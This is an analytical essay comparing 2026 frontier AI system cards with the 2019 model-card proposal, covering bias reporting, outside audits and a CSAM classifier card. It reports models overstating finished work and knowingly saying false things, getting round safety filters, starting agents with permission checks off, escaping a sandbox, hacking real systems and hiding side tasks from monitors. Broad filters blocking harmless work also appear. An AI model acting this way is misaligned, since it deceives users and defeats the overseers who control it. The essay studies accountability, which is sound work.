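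Anthropic had also not decided in advance what result would mean CB-2. It set notable scores for individual tests, and the model passed several of them, but the conclusion did not change. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's similar decision about Mythos 5.2 in November but asked what higher number would have led to the opposite decision. In the exercise for that model, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said the task would have been impossible in the available time without the model. Yet no plan submitted so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

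The CB-2 judgement supported the decision to release Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Because the model was generally strong in biology, Anthropic also restricted access to some research that could serve both medicine and weapons, which it had not done for weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. A mistaken judgement would therefore do less harm than if Anthropic had applied only its usual CB-1 safeguards.

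### Automated AI research

Another threshold covers models that could automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation is dramatically speeding up AI progress. To judge the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

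Anthropic's main evidence is that its own staff used Mythos 5.1 every day before release and did not find it close to replacing them. The model often stated easily checked guesses as facts and exaggerated how much of a task it had finished. Anthropic also scored it at 161.98 (95% confidence interval 158.20 to 169.00) on an index that combines many benchmarks, in line with the recent trend. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of research ability because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them.

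The judgement that the model remains below this threshold therefore depends largely on staff experience and on internal measures that Anthropic redacts. METR's outside tests were consistent with this judgement. The model may be only slightly below the threshold. In November, Mowshowitz disputed the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9.

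### Cybersecurity, harmful requests and agents

Anthropic reports four main tests of hacking ability, one based on a version of the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 was the strongest model overall that the company had released, and it did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of the tests. Anthropic therefore set Fable's filters with a wide safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless work, though less often than Fable 5's filters did at launch. All Fable users can still search source code for security flaws.

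The part on harmful requests covers child safety, suicide, eating disorders, elections and the topics in Anthropic's usage policy. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. A business that builds a product with its own system prompt cannot assume the same improvement, so it has good reason to run its own tests.

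Anthropic's system card covers differences between groups of people mainly in its bias tests. About three pages cover the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Anthropic also tests whether the model treats political views even-handedly. These tests help a school or a broadcaster, but an employer sorting job applications with Claude would still need error rates by group.

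The next part is about agents, models that use a computer to carry out tasks. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection. A company deciding whether to let the model read customers' emails could use that result, along with separate results for coding, computer use and web browsing.

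A test of political influence campaigns was harder to interpret. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between models and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they applied before anyone ran the test. If a high score would have been inconclusive anyway, only a low score could have affected the decision.

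### Alignment and outside testing

The alignment assessment is the longest part. In an automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But when it was under pressure from its instructions and judged the harm to be low, it was more willing than recent models to say things it knew to be false.

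Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 while its own staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or started other agents with their permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task. Even at that rate, a customer who gives the model access to important files has reason to limit what it can do, because a widely used model produces a great many outputs.

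Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside testers contributed to the biological, cybersecurity and AI research assessments, and the company uses their findings in its risk judgements and launch decisions. One tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The company also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

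Anthropic had already raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August risk report, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The 49 pages mainly support its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 did not raise the risk further, which left the rating at "low".

### Welfare and capabilities

The Mythos 5.1 system card has a section on the welfare of the model itself, which "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) does not propose. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances, studied its preferences between tasks and looked for signs of distress during training. The model's answers about its situation were mildly positive. Its most common concern was that those answers might be unreliable, since training could have taught it to sound content. The card's summary does not connect these findings to any decision about the release.

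The capability tests are more relevant to a customer choosing a model. They cover programming, science, law, office work, health and many languages. Anthropic reports that the new model matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task, which could help a software company decide whether to switch. The healthcare and language results each take up about two pages.

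### The 2019 template and the 2026 card

| Section in 2019 | In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, versions and contact link, but no size or design | Kept in part |
| Intended use | General or vetted use, with prohibited uses in a separate policy | Changed |
| Factors | No section on which groups or conditions should matter | Gone |
| Metrics | A measure for each test, sometimes with a notable score set beforehand | Kept |
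| Evaluation data | Separate descriptions for each test, some of it unpublished | Changed |
| Training data | One paragraph on types of source and cleaning | Changed |
| Quantitative analyses | Mostly comparisons with other models | Changed |
| Ethical considerations | Long parts on misuse, alignment and model welfare | Changed |
| Caveats and recommendations | Caveats beside the tests they concern | Kept in part |

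Without the section on factors, which would list the groups and conditions that the developers expected to matter, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic considered older speakers or people who write in dialect and decided not to test the model with them, or never thought of them.

The change to the test data is better justified. A language model trained on the web may already have seen the questions and answers in the public datasets that the 2019 paper recommended. Anthropic trusts the results from Dyno's sequences more because those sequences are unpublished. But outsiders can't repeat a test that uses unpublished data, a tradeoff that the makers of the smile detector did not face.

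### How OpenAI and Google arrange theirs

OpenAI also puts its safety-framework judgements in the card, but in a different place. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers other subjects for 70 pages before the section on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The card has about a page on model data and training, more than 20 pages on alignment, and another 28 on monitorability, which is how well people or software can detect bad behaviour, for example by reading the model's reasoning. Both companies tested whether a model can control what appears in that reasoning.

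None of the headings in those 70 pages mentions bias or fairness, though there may be tests for them under a general heading. The closest heading is one on users under 18. Health has its own section, with a standard benchmark and simulated conversations about mental health.

Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI dealt with a known fault, but weaker evidence about faults that have not yet caused an incident.

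For smaller releases, OpenAI has often published a short addendum to an existing card. The GPT-5.1 addendum, published in November 2025, gave updated safety scores and added tests on mental health and emotional reliance. Addenda are quick to read, but only for people who know the original card; others will find them hard to use. OpenAI gave its next flagship release a full card. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, begins with a change log and moves the Preparedness assessment near the front.

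Google divides the material between two documents for the same model. According to Google DeepMind, its safety reports contain the full evaluation results and plans for safeguards, and its model cards summarise them. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that model cards provide essential information, including known limitations, and that Google may update the cards as it revises a model.

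The longer documents are based on Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to a model from October. About ten pages cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including outside testing and a check on whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly. The title closely resembles that of the Safety and Security Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice, so Google may have had the European requirement in mind.

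Google's arrangement is the closest of the three companies' to the 2019 idea, because someone choosing a model can read a short card and leave the evidence to specialists. It also means Google has to publish two documents on time. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new model on 18 November, and five days later Google's list of model cards had no entry for it. Google may have published a card elsewhere or been slow to update the list.

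### Release day and corrections

Anthropic and OpenAI both dated their September cards to the day of release. To have a card ready by then, a developer has to test a model before it is finished. Anthropic tests several versions during training, then bases its final judgement on the version it plans to release and on the trend up to that point. Some results in a card therefore come from a version that no customer will use.

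The companies have published little about how they write the cards, but Anthropic's lists of corrections give some idea. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April. The next day the company removed a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it had attributed to the new one. It also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. Anthropic made changes to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after releasing it in June. These included correcting several graphs in which "Mythos" appeared instead of "Fable".

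These are small errors for documents of this size, and Anthropic listed them openly, though they suggest that the authors were working close to the deadline. One June revision reflected a change to the system. Within two days of the card's publication, Anthropic had altered a safeguard on using the model to develop other advanced language models, so that it now passed such requests to an Opus model. The model itself had not changed. Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguard but kept some material on the old version because the card's welfare section discussed it.

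### How long the cards are

In September 2026 Campsie and colleagues counted about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards. They also gave an average of about 30,700 words for "the system cards". The two figures cannot describe the same set of documents, because 476,000 words across 22 cards is an average of about 21,600.

The higher average probably covers only the documents that their developers call system cards, not shorter model cards such as Google's. The total leaves room for at most 15 documents of 30,700 words. If there were 15, the other seven would average about 2,200 words, or four to five pages. Anthropic's documents were the longest on average, and the Astra card was OpenAI's longest system card in the collection.

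Frontier system cards average 30,700 words, about 130 times the length of the median card on Hugging Face. Anthropic published three cards for successive Fable and Mythos models between June and November 2026, and Mowshowitz now focuses on what is new in each. That works for people who have read the earlier cards, but a hospital choosing its first model has to read the whole document.

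## Did the purpose travel with the form?

A reader who compares Anthropic's 210-page card of September 2026 with the 2019 proposal could reasonably draw any of three conclusions about what happened to the original purpose.

The most generous answer is that developers kept the substance. Mitchell and colleagues wanted them to test a model before other people relied on it, publish the results, warn against unsuitable uses and admit what they had not tested. Frontier developers now do all of this at great length. When OpenAI disclosed that ARC had tested only early versions of GPT-4, it was doing what the caveats section of the 2019 paper asked for. On this view, the cards cover different subjects because the products have changed. Samadi (2026) defends a cautious version of this argument in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*. Samadi writes that readers of the best cards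 can follow the reasoning from a test to a risk rating and then to a release decision, while weaker cards give a confident conclusion and too little of the reasoning behind it.

A harsher conclusion is that only the form survived. Companies kept the name, the citation and the habit of publishing something around release day, but each chooses its own tests and decides what to leave out. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework". Even if a company ran every test it described, those tests might not achieve their intended purpose.

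It is also possible that developers replaced the original purpose with a new one. The early proposals focused on ordinary errors, the people who suffer from them and the data behind them. Frontier system cards are mostly about weapons, hacking and loss of control. A card could serve the new purpose well without serving the old one. In the 2025 Transparency Index, Anthropic and OpenAI did far better on risks than on training data, which fits this view.

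Choosing between these views requires knowing what the cards contain, whether outsiders can check that information, who can use it, and what companies do differently as a result.

### What the cards report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much developers publish on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers published with a model's release and 248 sources that appeared later, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 enough detail to understand the result.

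Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers built the sample. They found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so a study of hate speech was included because it measured hate speech. They included developers' reports because a model had come out, and gave them a zero for every subject they skipped. Even without the comparison, the developers' scores are low. The quarterly figures for the 186 release reports average about 0.56, which is less than a developer would earn for vaguely mentioning every subject.

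Combining the quarterly figures by year shows that the subjects did not all move together.

| Average score in developers' release reports | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
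| Number of models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |

Environmental reporting collapsed and reporting on bias declined, although the average for bias recovered to 1.09 among the 11 models of the last quarter. Reporting on unequal performance, the subject closest to the disaggregated evaluation proposed in 2019, shows no clear trend after 2022, and its average was below 1 in every year. Most developers had never published detailed error rates by group, so they cannot have exchanged them for something else. For that part of the proposal, it is more accurate to say that only the form spread. An exchange better describes what happened to reporting on bias and the environment. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and the first two LLaMA models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

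A document's length does not indicate how well it covers these subjects. Anthropic's documents are the longest, but the company averaged 0.51 across the seven subjects, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 1.30 for Google. The researchers stopped collecting documents in October 2025, so the sample excludes the very long cards of 2026.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said that companies run these evaluations only when they help product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they did not want to look bad. The first interviewee also said that the company played down bias "given the current political climate". Sensitive content received more attention, partly because an offensive answer can embarrass a company. Ten interviews cannot establish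 how common these motives are, but they suggest that developers dropped some subjects for reasons unrelated to severe risk.

A developer could object that bias depends on context, because the maker of a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will use it for hiring or for writing poems. One interviewee said there were no evaluations for bias. Reuel and colleagues accept that a full assessment needs the context, but they chose their seven subjects because developers control them and can often assess them without knowing the application. The outside studies of bias support this. For other subjects, outsiders cannot supply the missing information. Only the developer knows who labelled the data and on what terms, and just 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned that labour.

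In its 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that its data came from the public internet, from partners, and from information that users and human trainers provided or generated. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored this account zero on how the company acquired its data.

A model's card may also leave out the products that companies build on the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and gathers information on each under six headings, two of which are evaluation and safety. It notes that nobody had clear answers to basic questions such as who develops the most influential agents and in which fields people use them. The model's card may not tell people who use an agent what it can do without asking permission.

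The study by Reuel and colleagues cannot show whether reporting on severe risks replaced reporting on fairness. It left out reports by testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) because those cover subjects like biological weapons. The figures don't suggest that work on weapons risks forced companies to stop reporting energy use. Google had the highest average score of the large developers and also published on dangerous capabilities.

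### Whether outsiders can check the claims

System cards devote the most pages to severe risk, so it is the fairest place to test whether their newer content is sound. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's argument, on which its system cards rely, that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. The three reviewers, who published through METR, read the internal version of the August report.

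Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable an impression, although its conclusion was probably correct.

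Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers never see the reviews that companies block, so they can't easily tell how typical a published one is.

METR obtained better terms for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could still redact information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. METR stated its main conclusions freely. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could speed up other developers.

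In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can now see that a well-informed outsider partly disagreed with the company, though they cannot settle the disagreement themselves.

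At least one outside review has been less critical. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted copy of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

Outside access can also improve a company's own knowledge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests, because a mistake had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. However honest Anthropic was, it could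 not have documented the fourth case during the seven months before August, because it did not know about it.

Better reporting would solve part of the problem. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests, sets out the details readers need to judge a test's rigour. If a company followed it, readers could recognise weak tests more easily. They would still have to trust that the company ran the tests as described and left none out.

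Brundage and colleagues think audits are needed because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which was the best that existing practice offered in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and assess the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have relevant experience but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

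In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, objects that an auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be wrong. Companies' claims about loss of control are too general for that, Cotra argues, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore recommends that outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. This is the better remedy when the science is at an early stage. But METR's November assessment shows why publishing is difficult, since the most useful evidence about a company's research is also the evidence its competitors most want.

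Even with complete access, a test may not show how a model behaves in use, because a model that recognises the test may behave better during it. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognised that they were being tested, and these explanations have opposite implications for customers. Companies can partly resolve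 this uncertainty by monitoring ordinary use, as Anthropic does with its own staff, but outsiders have even less access to those records than to the tests.

### Who can use and compare the cards

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that one short document would serve engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model. Experience from other kinds of corporate reporting suggests that this was unrealistic. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should first decide who a report is for and what decision it should help that reader make. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it.

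In 2026 the Partnership published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Their central idea is materiality. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace add that readers need standard topics and formats to compare companies, and consistent methods to compare one year with the next. The recommendations were not written for system cards, and Allison-Hope and Wallace note that these cards serve a different purpose.

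The test of materiality is still useful for a system card. A hospital choosing a model for its reception desk would probably decide differently if it learned that the model misunderstood speakers of one dialect twice as often as other speakers. Anthropic's interviews with Claude about Claude's circumstances probably wouldn't change the hospital's decision. Someone studying the welfare of AI systems would have the opposite priorities. A system card can include both kinds of information, but each reader has to find the relevant part among hundreds of pages.

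Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Blueprints of Trust* that cards without a common structure confuse people who are comparing products against their own needs and tolerance for risk. They work for Red Hat, a software company whose customers build on other developers' models. Their proposed card would be readable by software and give each known safety hazard an identifying number, much as the security industry numbers software flaws. A company could then check automatically whether a developer had fixed a hazard. The scheme suits faults that someone has found and named better than it suits an uneven error rate that nobody has measured.

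Developers have a good reason to resist fixed formats. Models improve so quickly that a standard test can stop distinguishing between them within a year, and a company that had to keep reporting it would publish only perfect scores. That justifies replacing tests, provided developers do so openly. A developer could report results from both the old and new tests for one release, so that readers can follow progress across the change. The objection is also weaker for basic facts, such as the languages a developer tested, which do not become obsolete when models improve.

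Direct evidence about readers is scarce and comes from smaller cards. Hugging Face questioned eight people, and Bhat and colleagues watched 16 people edit a card in an experiment. Evidence about readers of frontier system cards is mostly anecdotal. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who study rivals' cards to learn how those rivals train or monitor models, and would like more practical detail. Customers also rely on published results because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, running their own evaluations takes computing power.

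Other people depend on interpreters. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* mainly explains one of the report's three threat models. Depending on interpreters works when they share the reader's interests. Defenders of long cards could fairly point out that most people never read a company's accounts either and depend on analysts who do. But the people who interpret system cards in public mostly focus on severe risk and new capabilities, so a rejected job applicant gains little from their work.

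### Decisions inside companies

Some tests reported in system cards affect how companies release their models. Samadi describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard than Claude Sonnet 4, and how OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. In both cases a published policy linked a judgement about the model to a protective measure, and the card let outsiders see the link. The 2019 template did not link findings to protective measures, so a developer could fill in all nine sections, discover that a smile detector failed for older men and release it unchanged.

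Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave further examples in reply to Nathan Calvin, who had also criticised OpenAI over SB 53. In October 2026 Calvin questioned whether Anthropic's conduct matched its stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, which lists decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay of Mythos and the adoption of strong biological safeguards. Anthropic adopted the safeguards partly because of worrying results in trials of how much its models helped people.

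Calvin's own list supports the opposite conclusion. It includes a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show that risks were under control, and a legal framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures on Amodei's list were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

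These examples show that tests can change decisions. It is harder to tell whether publishing the results adds anything, because Anthropic would presumably have filtered dangerous biology requests without writing a card. Publication might help by making staff write down their reasons and by giving critics something to quote, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. Incidents seem to have had a more direct effect than cards, which are written for release day, too late to influence the model's training. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after models misbehaved in 2026.

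David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, published that month by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

The training slowdown gives OpenAI's reply some support. Robinson criticized the culture, which does not show that any particular report was inaccurate. Still, whoever leads the writing of such reports is well placed to see how much influence the reports have. If the criticism is right, a company can produce careful documents while basing the decisions they describe on something else, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling. A resignation alone is weak evidence of that. A record of when draft cards changed releases would be stronger evidence,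 but companies do not usually publish their drafts.

### The classifier card of November 2026

OpenAI published a very different document on 16 November 2026, the day before its system card for GPT-6.2, and called it a model card (OpenAI, 2026). It describes a classifier, a program that estimates how likely an image is to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but new images have no fingerprint on file, so a classifier has to judge them. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for any classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety tools, including one that OpenAI connected to the classifier at launch.

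The card follows much of the 2019 template, with sections on the model's architecture, the make-up of the data, intended uses, known limitations and performance across demographic groups. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such images, using restricted data from past cases. ROOST notes that OpenAI was frank in the card about weaker results for the youngest children and about what it had not tested, such as video.

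Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praised the document. Margaret Mitchell was one of the five authors, so the praise came partly from the lead author of the original proposal. The most important figures they drew from the card were these:

| Abuse images in the test set | Correctly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged Black | 61.3% | 38.7% |
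| Other reported racial groups | 84.5% to 90.3% | 9.7% to 15.5% |

The share of abuse images the classifier missed is the false negative rate from the 2019 paper. It was 2.5 to 4 times as high for images tagged Black as for the other groups. If real cases resemble the test set, the classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images of Black children, compared with 97 to 155 in the other groups. A single average would have hidden this difference, as the overall accuracy figures for face analysis did in 2017.

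The precision of the 61.3% figure depends on how many images it is based on. With only 100, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 71%, still well below the lowest result for the other groups, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap unless the sample was very small. The categories are a bigger problem because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. The tags therefore cannot show whether skin tone, lighting or something else in the images caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru had approached that question by using a dermatologist's scale.

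OpenAI also reported how the classifier worked on images that people had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the company's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 100 images and 20 were abusive, the classifier would flag 52 and find about the same 20, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to about 38%. Human reviewers would look at far fewer innocent images.

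Results on real uploads matter because abuse images are rare among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a test set with equal numbers of abusive and other images, about 99% of its flags would be correct. On a platform where 100 of every million uploads are abusive, it would catch 85 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A platform that planned its staffing from the test set alone would have too few reviewers. The card explains this difference and includes trials by outside companies. At one company, fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the images flagged with high confidence were previously unknown abuse images.

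The praise was not entirely impartial, because one of the five authors, Camille François, belongs to ROOST, and ROOST, Mitchell and others had been campaigning for this kind of card. The five still reported the racial gap prominently and asked OpenAI to find the cause and show improvement. They could not say whether competing classifiers are better or worse, because no other developer publishes a card.

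*Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an earlier Tech Policy Press article by several of the same people, offers an explanation for that silence. It argues that competition made model cards normal elsewhere, because developers choosing among hundreds of similar models favoured those with reliable information. A few suppliers dominate child safety tools, so their customers had little power to insist on them. The first company to publish a card would also be the only one with a known fault. OpenAI could accept that more easily than a company that depends on selling such software, because OpenAI gives the classifier away.

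### Why the original form worked here

The classifier has one task, and every answer it gives is right or wrong. NCMEC's past cases supplied images that people had already identified, so OpenAI could count the errors and break them down by group. OpenAI also knows who the users are, because it approves each organisation, which must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Such an organisation can respond to a false negative rate by lowering the score at which an image goes to a reviewer and accepting the extra work, or by keeping another detection method running alongside. The 2019 paper assumed readers like these, and its template was written for classifiers.

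The card gives safety teams better information, but it will help the children in the missed images only if OpenAI improves the classifier or platforms adjust how they use it. By early December, neither had had much time to do so.

A general-purpose model such as GPT-6.2 cannot have a card like this for everything it does. Its users range from schoolchildren to banks, and it poses the same problems for the 2019 template that GPT-4 did. Nobody can list every use, and even correct answers can do harm. On these points, defenders of the modern system card are right that the form had to change.

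But people use general-purpose models for many narrow tasks, and developers can grade the answers to some of them. A developer could measure how often a model mishears speakers with different accents, or how often it gives different advice to patients who describe the same symptoms in different dialects. Developers already test particular uses when they consider them important enough. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on health, and Anthropic reports separate results for attacks on coding and web browsing.

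The strongest objection to this is that results from a laboratory may not carry over to a customer's product, where different instructions, filters and users could change the error rate. A hospital would still have to test its own system, but it would have a better idea of what to look for, just as a platform using the CSAM classifier now knows to check its results for Black children. Developers could publish their test results as short cards for the most common uses, separate from the long account of severe risks. They would have to choose which uses and groups to cover, and the factors section proposed in 2019 was meant to make them explain that choice.
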